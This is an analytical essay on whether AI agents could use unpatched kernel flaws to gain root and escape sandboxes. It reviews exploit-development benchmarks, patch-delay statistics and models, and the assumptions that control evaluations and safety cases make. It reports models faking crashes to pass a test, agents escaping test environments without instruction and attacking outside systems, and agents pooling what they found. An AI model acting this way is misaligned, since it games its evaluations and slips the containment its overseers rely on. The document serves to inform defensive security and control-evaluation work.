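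V8 is unusually well defended, and a browser flaw adds little for an agent that can already run commands under the user's account. ExploitBench is relevant because it shows how far models got in developing exploits in spring 2026. A test that counted every crash as a success would have given GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview fairly similar scores.

### When exploit code is public

Jang and colleagues tested models on 45 tasks covering 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. They gave models each task with and without existing code that demonstrated the flaw, and both versions included a description of the flaw and its fix. To solve a task, a model had to gain one specific ability that is a step toward control of the system, such as changing a chosen piece of kernel memory, but did not have to become root.

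| Model | Linux, no code (of 25) | Linux, with code (of 25) | Windows, no code (of 20) | Windows, with code (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These models ran in different agent software, which also affects the scores. Across all 11 combinations of model and software, the example code raised the number of solved tasks from 37 to 113 out of 495.

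Weak models scored near zero even when given the example code. This result probably overstates the skill needed to use a published exploit, because Jang and colleagues required outcomes that the example code did not produce by itself. If a public exploit already works on the target machine, an agent may only have to run it, but none of the tests described here measured that simplest case.

Retrying also helps a good deal. When Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the 25 Linux tasks five more times with the example code, it solved between 8 and 13 in each run but solved 21 at least once.

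A published exploit may have been written for a slightly different kernel from the one it is used against. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, tested how much that matters on Android, which uses a modified Linux kernel. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, write 17 privilege escalation exploits, then adapt each to a newer version of the same kernel branch and to a neighbouring branch. All 34 adaptations worked, at a median cost of $12 for the newer version and $33 for the neighbouring branch. The model also got exploits working on real Pixel phones in 12 of 14 trials.

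GPT-5.6 Sol was adapting its own work and had all its files and notes, so adapting someone else's code would probably take more effort. Still, running a different kernel version looks like a weak defence once an exploit exists.

### When only the fix is public

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave two OpenAI models the fixes for 100 Linux kernel flaws. For each flaw, the models worked in a virtual machine with a kernel from just before the fix, and they could not search the internet. Human researchers had already exploited all 100 flaws for a Google reward programme.

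GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest reasoning level, triggered 56 of the flaws, while GPT-5.1 Codex, at a medium level, triggered 47. Each success took Codex Max 12 minutes on average and cost about $2.50. When Codex Max tried every flaw a second time, its total rose to 63. Further attempts at the remaining flaws added only one more.

The researchers counted any genuine kernel crash as a success. In four cases a model used its debugging tools to fake a crash, and the researchers counted these as failures. They did not ask the models to gain root, so the results correspond to the "triggered the flaw" column of ExploitBench and give little indication of how many of the 100 flaws the models could have used to gain privileges.

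Remembering exploits from training data seems to explain little of the models' success. The stronger model triggered 59% of the flaws fixed before its training data ended and 52% of those fixed afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether a flaw depended on precise timing mattered more. The same model triggered 49 of the 76 flaws that did not, but only 7 of the 24 that did.

When Pu and colleagues withheld the developers' note on each fix, the stronger model's successes fell from 56 to 39. A note that leaves out the security consequences, like the one on the Copy Fail fix, may therefore slow a model down, but the model can often trigger the flaw using the changed code alone.

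### Getting from a crash to root

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the step after Patch-to-PoC. Models received an input that already triggered the flaw and had two hours to produce a complete exploit. Of the 898 cases, 193 came from the Linux kernel and required the model to gain kernel-level privileges. With some standard defences switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the kernel cases and Mythos Preview solved 12. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved one each.

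Even 22 of 193 is only 11%, but not every case in the set is solvable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the test creators' estimate that 60–70% of all 898 flaws allow an attacker to run code with the defences off. Wang and colleagues also rejected exploits that succeeded through a different flaw from the intended one, whereas an agent on a real machine could use any flaw that worked.

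In June 2026, Anthropic tested its own models on recently fixed flaws. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws, according to Anthropic. The company also tested the model on 21 Windows kernel flaws without source code. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model crashed Windows with 18 of them and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. The flaws became public in January and February, after the models' training data ended.

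Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) reports that the first Firefox exploit was ready within an hour of Mozilla issuing the fix. The Firefox release containing that fix came out 18 days later, so even fully updated copies had the flaw until then. Mythos Preview did better than the other models, which produced four Firefox exploits between them.

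Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, and some people suspected exaggeration. To check, the research group Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributes some of the doubts to results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and to older tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

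An index of this kind depends on which tests it includes, and most of these measure how well a model builds exploits, which is the relevant skill for flaws that are already public. Epoch AI concluded that if models of this class became widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

### Seventeen working exploits from a public model

By November 2026, a public model regularly got past the crash stage. Shehada and Qian began with 10,301 Linux kernel vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2024 and September 2026. Automated filters and model reviews removed those that did not seem usable by an ordinary Android app, leaving 152. For each remaining vulnerability, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the public fix and a virtual Android device with the flaw.

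| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel CVEs collected | 10,301 |
| Apparently usable on Android | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Full privilege escalation | 17 |

In the last stage, the exploit had to gain root access and read a protected file on a fresh device that the model had never been able to inspect, with the normal defences active. Successes took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321. Including screening and all failed attempts, the cost was $1,692 per working exploit. The median exploit worked in nine of ten repeat trials.

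GPT-5.6 Sol gained full control with 45% of the flaws it could trigger. Six months earlier, the best public model in ExploitBench had done so with one of 41 flaws. The targets are too different for a precise comparison, but public models no longer usually stop at a crash.

The model might do better on an ordinary Linux machine than it did in this study. Android blocks apps from parts of the kernel that an ordinary Linux account can often reach, and such restrictions caused more than 60% of the failures to trigger a flaw. The model triggered 21 flaws without turning them into verified exploits, and 16 of those attempts failed because they reached their $1,250 spending limit. A higher limit would probably have produced more exploits.

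In the first row of the table, only 17 of 10,301 published kernel flaws, or about one in 600, led to a working exploit. The ratio would be different on a Linux server, but the number of unpatched CVEs clearly overstates the number of ways to become root.

Shehada and Qian found no earlier public exploit for ten of the 17 flaws. The other seven, including one of the two Dirty Frag flaws, had public exploits, but the model could not search the web for them. Cyentia found that large organisations put off patching flaws without known exploits. That is harder to justify now that a public model can write some of the missing exploits in less than a day. Fixes for these 17 flaws took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones, based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone.

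### Open models are months behind

Restricting access to the strongest models has delayed the spread of similar capabilities for only a limited time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, compares Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer cannot block or monitor requests. In Anthropic's own comparison on browser-engine flaws, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

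Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months across twelve security tests. Other evaluators put the gap at four to seven months. In an October 2026 study, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 develop attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each one came out.

Attack records do not yet show a matching change. Lbath and colleagues found that, for flaws CISA added to its KEV catalogue within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code also appeared no sooner in 2026 than in earlier years. Lbath and colleagues suggest that attackers may not yet use these models at scale, or may use them in ways the catalogues do not record.

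Like the low overall rate of exploitation, those records are weak reassurance about an agent that is already on the machine.

### Practice machines and disabled safeguards

The tests give models advantages that a deployed agent might lack. In the kernel tests, the model could crash its target repeatedly and start again from a clean copy. On a build server, every crash would interrupt other people's jobs, so an agent that needed many tries would probably be noticed before it succeeded. That risk is lower once an exploit is finished, since Shehada and Qian's typical exploit worked nine times out of ten.

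Models in these tests also had debugging tools that show what the kernel is doing. These tools seem to make little difference to whether a model can trigger a flaw. When Pu and colleagues removed the debugger, the stronger model triggered one flaw fewer in 100 and the weaker one triggered as many as before. They did not test whether a debugger matters more for the harder step of turning a crash into control.

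Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the models' safeguards disabled, under special agreements with the developers. The scores therefore reflect what the models can do, though public versions might refuse the same tasks. Ability is the more useful measure for judging what an agent could do if its training had gone wrong, because such an agent might not refuse.

### When nothing is public

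Until recently, AI models fell well short of the skill needed to find an unknown flaw and exploit it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never succeeded in developing exploits on its own. Mythos Preview did far better. Anthropic employees without security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

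Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Organisations that used it recorded many more serious vulnerabilities in April and May 2026 than in 2025, but they also had large budgets for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

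Lbath and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment without being told to. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape, then attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, both confirmed the incident.

The security company Trail of Bits reported in August 2026 that a model escaped a virtual machine through recently disclosed flaws. After updates, the model escaped through flaws whose fixes the distributor had not yet shipped, and finally it escaped mainly through previously unknown flaws.

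### A privilege escalation test without missing patches

A model's score on "Linux privilege escalation" may have nothing to do with any of this. One widely used test set has 12 cases, each in its own Debian virtual machine with a single planted weakness. The model starts with an ordinary account and has to become root. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, list what the cases contain:

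| Weakness | Cases |
|---|---|
| Programs or accounts with excessive rights | 3 |
| Weak, reused or carelessly stored passwords | 3 |
| Passwords or login keys exposed in files or command history | 3 |
| Badly configured scheduled tasks | 2 |
| Membership of a group with administrator-like rights | 1 |

All 12 are mistakes in configuration or password handling, and installing every available update would fix none of them. A good score shows that a model can search a machine for an administrator's mistakes. It is weak evidence that the model can exploit kernel flaws, because for those it has to understand a fault in complex code and turn a crash into control of the machine. A low score is also weak evidence that an unpatched machine is safe, especially if a working exploit for its kernel is already public.

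## How often a known flaw is open on the machine an agent uses

An agent can exploit a known flaw only if the flaw is open on the machine it uses. Nobody seems to have measured how often known flaws are open on the machines where agents work, but patch times from other machines allow a rough estimate. The estimate covers the chance that a machine still lacks a particular fix and the number of usable flaws open on it at the same time.

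### A constant chance of patching

The simplest model assumes that every unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the fix each day, however long it has already waited. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used this model to compare the speed of patching with the speed at which people write exploits. After t days,

share patched = 1 − exp(−bt)

where b sets the speed. Lohn and Jackson assumed that half of the machines have the fix after about 100 days. That makes b equal to ln 2 / 100, or about 1/144 per day, so roughly 0.7% of the remaining machines get the fix each day.

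They took the 100 days from the 2015 study of 8.4 million computers, although that study's median was 45 days, which would make b about 1/65. They say they care less about exact values than about how the quantities relate. In this model, the 90% patch time is always ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.32, times the 50% patch time, whatever the value of b, so any study that reports both can be used to test the model. All figures in the table are in days.

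| Measurement | 50% patch time | 90% patch time in the model | 90% patch time observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH on company servers | 22 | 73 | 317 |
| All 112 programs on company servers | 56 | 186 | 282 |
| 12 applications on company computers | 67 | 223 | 200 |
| Microsoft patches in small businesses | 7.7 | 25.6 | 38.6 |
| Other updates in small businesses | 5.7 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| KEV flaws in 2025, from CISA's listing | about 18 | about 60 | just under 280 |

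The last machines took longer to patch than the model predicts in every row except applications on company computers. That row leaves out machines that were never patched, which removes the slowest part of the tail. The two server rows also leave out these machines but still have long tails.

The model fits the OpenSSH data worst. It predicts that about one server in 22,000 will still be unpatched by day 317, but the scans counted one in ten as unpatched. Some of those servers probably had the fix already, since West and Moore showed that version numbers can hide backported fixes. The small-business figures, which Williams reports from Acronis's data, avoid this problem because they come from software on the machines themselves. Their slowest tenth begins 1.3 to 1.5 times later than the model predicts, so the slowest patching does lag behind the model, but perhaps by less than the OpenSSH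 row suggests.

### Slow machines make the long tail

We should expect a long tail if some machines are much harder to patch than others. *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) describes an organisation where staff patched about 400 of 1,800 servers (22%) by hand because the decisions involved were extremely hard or impossible to automate. One participant said a client might refuse a restart because several missions were under way.

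Suppose that half of the automated servers get a fix within 10 days and half of the manual ones within 100 (both times are invented), and that each group follows the constant-chance model. Half of all the servers would then have the fix after 14 days and 90% after 114. If all the servers shared a single constant chance and half still had the fix after 14 days, 90% would have it after 46. An unpatched server's chance of getting the fix is about 5% on the first day but only 0.7% on day 100, because nearly all the servers left are manual ones.

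A machine that has missed one fix for three months probably gets most fixes late, so an agent that finds one old flaw there has a good chance of finding others. Acronis attributes the longest delays in its own data to computers that miss maintenance windows, stay offline or don't finish restarting. Only 0.7% of Microsoft patches in its snapshot had failed to install, so most of the slow machines could presumably be patched if someone tried.

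Developers' times to repair a flaw follow a similar pattern to users' times to install the fix. In both, a minority of cases takes far longer than the median suggests. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) found that software projects took a median of 34 days to fix a published flaw, with a 20% chance that it was still unfixed after 150 days. Under the constant-chance model, that chance would fall to 20% after 79 days. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) fitted several standard curves to repair times in Maven, a large collection of Java libraries, and found that only the gamma and log-normal distributions passed its test.

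### Several flaws open at once

The average number of open flaws equals the rate at which new ones appear times the average time each stays open. This is Little's law, and it holds however the delays are distributed, as long as the long-run averages are stable. Suppose a machine gets 12 new flaws a year that an agent could use to gain privileges on it. This number and the three delays in the table are invented. With a mean delay of 30 days, the average number open is 12 × 30 / 365, or about one.

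If flaws arrive independently at a steady rate and each closes independently, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none is open is exp(−m), where m is the average number open. With an average of one, no flaw is open about 37% of the time.

| Mean delay | Average number open | Share of the time with none open |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.23 | 79% |
| 30 days | 0.99 | 37% |
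| 90 days | 2.96 | 5% |

If the mean patching delay falls from 90 days to 30, the machine still has a known flaw open most of the time. With a mean delay of a week, it has one open about a fifth of the time.

The result depends just as much on the rate of 12 flaws a year, which is an invented figure. Shehada and Qian's Android study gives a rough check. In it, a public model built working exploits for 17 kernel flaws disclosed over 33 months, or about six a year. At that rate, with a mean patch delay of 30 days, a machine would have no open flaw 61% of the time. An ordinary Linux machine, with fewer restrictions, might have more exploitable flaws.

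This calculation requires the mean delay, but most patching studies report the median. In the constant-chance model the mean is only 1.44 times the median, but a long tail of slow patches makes the ratio much larger. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, found a mean 10.7 times the median among 1,672 resolved issues from Apache's software projects. In the invented example with manual and automated servers, the median is 14 days and the mean is 43. With 12 flaws a year, using the median would put the share of time with no open flaw at 63%, when the correct figure is 24%.

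Infosecurity Magazine's *Enterprise Cybersecurity Software Fails 20% of the Time, Warns Absolute Security* reports that critical Windows updates on company laptops were delayed by an average of 127 days. Acronis's median was 7.7 days. Absolute Security and Acronis observe different machines and may start counting the delay at different points, so the tail of long delays explains only part of the gap. With a mean delay of 127 days, a machine affected by 12 relevant flaws a year would have about four open on average.

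Patch lag also excludes any time when a flaw is public but has no fix. Przymus and colleagues found that projects took a median of 67 days to fix flaws that need local access, compared with about 28 for flaws reachable over a network. The association was weak, and the study covered only fixes whose developers mentioned the CVE number. Still, the result suggests that local flaws may be public for longer before owners can install a fix.

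### Flaws that arrive in bursts

Vulnerabilities are often disclosed in clusters rather than independently, as in the run from Copy Fail to Fragnesia. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues found the same kind of clustering among 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects (*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, 2026).

If the same 12 flaws a year arrive in four bursts of three, and each flaw stays open for 30 days, the average number open is still about one. But the share of time with no open flaw rises from 37% to 72%, and the rest of the time there are usually three. An agent is therefore less likely to find an open flaw on a random day, but when it finds one, it usually has two others to try if the first fails.

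Flaws can also close together, because a restart into a new kernel normally activates every kernel fix in that version. If an administrator updates and restarts a machine every 60 days, the mean delay is 30 days. With 12 flaws arriving independently each year, the machine then has no open flaw 44% of the time. Closing flaws together changes the estimate much less than bursts of disclosures do.

A burst may also lengthen the delay, because the same people have more to patch. In the issue trackers Stucke studied, problems took about three times as long to resolve in projects where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. About 94% of Apache's issues arrived in such projects. If work kept arriving that fast indefinitely, the backlog would keep growing and there would be no stable average for Little's law to describe. A single machine is usually better off than an issue tracker because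 one update can close many flaws at once, but if nobody updates the machine, the number of open flaws keeps rising.

The long tail of patching delays makes the number of open flaws slow to change. Yun and colleagues derive a formula for the correlation between the number of open flaws on one day and the number some time later. The formula gives a correlation of 0.40 after 90 days for the invented mixture of manual and automated servers. The correlation would be only 0.12 if the chance of patching were constant and the mean delay were the same. An operator who checks a machine in January and again in April therefore learns less from the second check than if the two counts were independent.

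### Twenty machines and one image

An operator with many machines has to worry about the least patched ones. Suppose 9% of a company's machines are far behind on patches. Qualys found that 9% of instances of KEV-listed vulnerabilities were still open after a year, and Absolute Security found that nearly 10% of company computers are permanently unpatched. Neither figure is specific to machines that run agents, and the first counts vulnerability instances instead of machines, so 9% is only a plausible assumption.

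If agents work on 20 machines and each machine independently has a 9% chance of being a laggard, the chance that at least one is a laggard is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or 85%. The expected number of laggards is 1.8.

Machines built from a shared image are not independent. If all 20 start from one image and nobody updates them afterwards, they are all current or all out of date. If the image has a 9% chance of being a laggard, the chance of having any vulnerable machine is also 9%, compared with 85% for independent machines, but if one is vulnerable, all 20 are. With four images and five machines on each, the chance of having any vulnerable machine is 31%. The expected number of laggards is 1.8 in all three cases.

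Which arrangement is safer depends on the outcome the operator most wants to avoid. If a single escape would be a disaster, 20 separately maintained machines are the riskiest choice. A shared image makes an escape less likely and is easier to check, but one missed update can expose every task at once. Running all 20 tasks on the same machine also avoids giving an agent 20 independent chances to find a machine that is behind on patches.

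The share of organisations with a known flaw is often high even when most of their machines have none. The monitoring company Datadog reports that 87% of organisations have at least one known exploitable vulnerability in a service they run. This figure is close to the 85% above only by coincidence, because Datadog counts organisations of all sizes and looks at their services, not agents' machines.

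### Present is not the same as exploitable

The calculations so far assume that an agent could use every relevant flaw. A security scanner would report many more, because it typically matches the names and versions of installed software against a list of known flaws. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a match is a real problem. It includes 75 cases from popular open-source projects in which a library used by the project had a known flaw. Security experts examined whether each flaw affected the project.

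| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The flaw affects the project | 22 |
| The project never reaches the vulnerable code | 38 |
| Another reason, such as configuration, environment or missing code | 15 |

Of the flagged flaws, 29.3% were relevant. If the hypothetical 12 flaws a year were scanner matches and the same share applied, about 3.5 a year would be relevant. With a 30-day mean delay, the machine would then have no relevant flaw open 75% of the time. This reduction should not be applied to a list that already leaves out irrelevant flaws.

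It may also be too generous for privilege escalation. VEX-Bench covers libraries inside applications, where an attacker can reach only the code that the application uses. An agent with a command line can call many parts of the kernel directly, so fewer kernel flaws are likely to be out of reach, though some still will be. For example, October's flaw in the VMware graphics driver should be irrelevant on a machine that doesn't use the driver. With only 75 cases, sampling error alone would allow a true share from about 20% to 40%. The cases also came from proposed updates, not a random sample of alerts.

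Models can also sort real problems from false alarms fairly well. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of the cases correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 judged 88%, while answering "not affected" every time would have scored 71%. A defender could use this ability to decide what to patch first, and an agent could use it to decide which flaw to try.

Even a reachable flaw can't be used without a working exploit. Lohn and Jackson therefore multiplied the share of machines still unpatched by the share of flaws that have an exploit. The result rises as exploits appear and falls as patches spread. It peaks at 41% on day 55 and is 8.5% after a year. These figures cover only flaws disclosed before a patch existed, which Lohn and Jackson put at 22% of the total.

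Both numbers now look low. The one-year figure comes from the constant-chance model, which leaves out the long tail, and the peak is based on how quickly people wrote exploits before models could help. When Lohn and Jackson assumed that every flaw had an exploit immediately, exposure rose sharply, and installing patches faster helped much more than writing them faster.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) calibrates its model on the KEV catalogue and finds that the daily chance of exploitation falls as an unpatched flaw ages. This is plausible for outside attackers, who may move on to newer targets, but less convincing for an agent already on the machine, because people have had more time to publish exploit code for an old flaw.

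Other defences, such as Android's restrictions on apps or Ubuntu's stopgap for Copy Fail, can stop an exploit even when the flaw and the code are both present. Nobody has measured how often these defences are active on agents' machines, so any percentage for this step would be a guess.

### Starting from a fresh image

Disposable machines can avoid most of the delay. Suppose an operator rebuilds the sandbox image every week with all available fixes and starts each task from the newest image. A fix then waits 3.5 days on average. If 12 relevant flaws a year arrive independently, a new sandbox would have none of them open about 89% of the time. With a rebuild only every 90 days, the share falls to 32%. A task that runs for days adds to the delay. The rebuilding schedules are also invented.

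Rebuilding helps only if it brings in new versions. Datadog found that the median software dependency was 278 days out of date, 63 days more than the year before. Many of those old versions may have no serious flaw, but frequent releases don't seem to keep components current automatically. For a container, the 89% figure also excludes flaws in the host's kernel.

### Passwords and configuration mistakes

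An agent may not need an unpatched flaw to gain more privileges. It might instead find a password in a file, an access key with excessive rights or a badly configured task that runs as root. If these are common, the estimates above could be correct but matter little, because the agent would use one of these easier methods.

Breach statistics appear to answer this objection. Help Net Security reports that exploitation of vulnerabilities has overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. Exploitation accounted for 31% of cases and credential abuse for 13%, according to Security Point Break (2026), though some of the fall in credential abuse came from a change in Verizon's categories. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on investigations by its security firm Mandiant, ranks exploits first for the sixth year running, at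 32% of intrusions. Stolen credentials account for 9% in the same report, according to SecurityWeek.

But these figures all describe how attackers first got in, and an agent already has access. For the later stages of an attack, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team found that weaknesses in accounts and access rights played a material part in almost 90% of the cases it investigated, and that attackers increasingly used stolen credentials and tokens to escalate privileges. "Material part" is a loose test, and a case that meets it can also involve an unpatched flaw. Even so, this is stronger evidence for the objection than the entry statistics are against it.

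Configuration mistakes may also last longer than missing patches. Barracuda's *What companies patch, and what they don't* (2026) reports that the problems that stay open longest are default credentials, weak encryption settings and old certificates, because nothing on the machine prompts anyone to fix them. Of these, default credentials could help an agent become root, while weak encryption and old certificates rarely would.

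The objection is strongest on a developer's laptop, where the agent can often read access keys already. It is weaker in a sandbox whose operator has removed the credentials and checked the configuration, because an unpatched kernel may be the main route left. A stolen cloud key can give the agent access to other systems without escaping the sandbox, while a kernel flaw can give it control of the host and of other people's tasks on it.

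In an invented example, 40% of machines have a usable credential or configuration mistake, 20% have a usable unpatched flaw, and the two are independent. An agent then has at least one route to higher privileges on 52% of the machines. Patching everything would reduce that only to 40%, while removing all the mistakes would reduce it to 20%. But if the operator had already cut the mistakes to 5% of machines, the agent would have a route on 24%, and patching everything would reduce that to 5%.

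## What safety evaluations of agents assume about patching

A control evaluation usually involves a red team, people or models who try to get something forbidden past the safeguards, and the researchers record how often the red team succeeds. The result describes one agent with one set of safeguards on particular machines. A developer who wants to conclude that the agent is safe in deployment needs an argument that connects the evaluation setting to the deployment setting.

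The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "safety case" for an organised argument that a system can be trusted in one specific setting, whether in training or in use. AISI suggests that a safety case for control might use a red team's attempt to break the safeguards as evidence. It also aims to develop control evaluations realistic enough to estimate how secure a deployment would be. Patching is part of the setting, because the same agent behind the same safeguards may be confined on one kernel but able to become root on another.

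AISI also wants safety case sketches to be detailed, even where the details are guesses, because flaws are easier to find in a detailed argument. A high-level argument can easily leave out patching.

### Whether the sandbox and its host are sound

Any test of a possibly hostile agent relies on the sandbox and host to contain the agent. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted on real outside systems, and they gave different causes. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

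None of the incidents was attributed to a missing patch. Anthropic's models got into the outside systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models did in tests and training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration.

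This counts against treating slow patching as the main way agents get out of a test environment. Installing every available update would not have closed an internet connection that someone had left open or fixed a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about.

The evidence is narrower than the figure of 481 million transcripts suggests. Anthropic's search started from signs of internet access, so it doesn't measure how often agents gained higher rights on the test machines. Most of what the three organisations disclosed also comes from exercises in which the models were told to attack something. OpenAI's July account mentions privilege escalation after the first flaw but doesn't specify whether the escalation relied on known flaws. The company's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the flaws that gave the models greater access as novel.

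OpenAI reported the previously unknown flaw to the maker of the affected software, a widely used kind of tool that stores and distributes software packages. Once the maker releases a fix, every other organisation that runs the tool will have its own patch lag.

OpenAI is the only one of the three to state the assumption outright. It had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident. Such testing can show that the attacks people thought of don't work, but it can't rule out a flaw that nobody has found. Patching can't rule one out either, as Trail of Bits found when its model kept escaping after updates.

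The best response is to avoid depending on a single barrier. OpenAI has since built network controls meant to ensure that one compromised task or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Separate barriers help against both known and unknown flaws, provided they don't share the weak component. Two nested containers on the same host still use one kernel, so they amount to a single barrier against a kernel flaw.

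Keeping the monitoring off the host helps for a similar reason, since it then doesn't depend on the host's patches, although it doesn't contain the agent. OpenAI's sandboxes execute a model's actions, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can run elsewhere, where an agent that became root in the sandbox would not control it. When OpenAI later ran its monitors on records of the incident, they were very effective at flagging the activity. At AISI, an alert about data leaving a test system led staff to end all the runs and isolate the machines within an hour.

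No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines in AISI's own sandbox, so the absence of escapes is weak evidence of how secure those machines were. AISI sensibly concludes that containment should not depend on the model not trying to escape.

### Whether test machines match the machines in use

In their published accounts of these incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI do not mention how far behind on patches the test machines were, or how that compared with machines in ordinary use. AISI aims to estimate deployment security from control evaluations, which implies that the test and deployment settings should be similar in whatever affects the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers sandboxing in training and evaluations separately from sandboxing in internal deployments, so the company at least recognises two settings.

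The organisations are much more open about another difference between testing and deployment. They switch off some safeguards in capability tests to find out the most a model can do, and AISI points out that the models it tested are not commercially available in that configuration. In an evaluation created after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software that customers get.

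Leaving out those safeguards errs on the side of caution, because it makes a test harsher than deployment. A difference in patching can make the test milder than deployment. Researchers may well build a test machine from a recent image, while the deployed agent works on a laptop that nobody has restarted for a month or on a build server that nobody is responsible for.

Suppose that a red team makes 200 attempts to escape from a fully patched machine and never succeeds. (The figures are invented.) With 95% confidence, the chance of success per attempt on that machine is below about 1.5%. Suppose also that 20% of the machines in deployment have a usable known flaw, and that a finished exploit works 90% of the time. An agent with the exploit would succeed in 18% of attempts on a randomly chosen machine. Another thousand failed attempts on the patched machine would lower the 1.5% bound but would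 not change the 18% estimate.

The mismatch can also make a result look too alarming. If the test machine runs an old kernel or has some standard defences switched off, as in the main kernel tests in ExploitGym, the agent may succeed where it would fail in deployment.

Disposable hosts are the strongest reply, because an operator can build the test and working machines from the same image on the same day. If the agent runs in a container, the host kernels must match too. In their accounts, none of the three organisations recommends this or sets a time limit for patching, although OpenAI is moving towards more isolated sandboxes for tasks that run untrusted code.

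In the invented rebuilding schedules, rebuilding an image every 90 days instead of weekly makes an open flaw about six times as likely. That increase is small next to a 100-fold drop in attempts, which could suggest that the number of attempts matters more than how often a flaw is open. I think a safety case should not rely heavily on this comparison.

OpenAI measured the drop on a single evaluation, with models that were trying to cheat on a test. An agent following instructions that an outsider had planted might respond differently to the same system prompt.

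### Whether becoming root takes rare skill

Public documents state this assumption more openly than the other assumptions. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how to write the part of a safety case showing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Whether a model would attempt an attack matters much less if it can't carry one out.

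In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

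Patch lag alone doesn't overturn that judgement, because catastrophic harm takes far more than root on one machine, but it does weaken one part of the reasoning. The skill needed to become root depends on what other people have published, so a model that can't find new flaws may still become root on a machine that is two months behind on patches. A test made up only of configuration mistakes would not reveal that.

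Agents can also become more capable by sharing what they learn. OpenAI found that agents meant to work separately had pooled their discoveries, which let them do far more than one might have managed alone. An inability argument based on testing one agent at a time would not account for this.

Fast patching removes the easy routes to privilege escalation but leaves the hard ones. How much this helps depends on how capable the model is. A weak model may fail to exploit a known flaw even when given example code. The strongest models have found and exploited previously unknown flaws, so patching slows them down but may not stop them. Patching probably makes the most difference for models in between, which can use a published exploit but can't discover new flaws. Many of the agents now running on laptops and build servers may be in that range, and open-weight models are moving into it.

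Giving an agent an ordinary account with few rights is only partial protection, because a privilege escalation flaw can let the agent get around the account's limits. Limits enforced elsewhere still hold. If the machine holds no valuable credentials and a separate system controls its network connections, an agent that becomes root gains much less. AISI is building finer network controls into its simulated networks and now requires a positive justification for internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

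### How long a result stays valid

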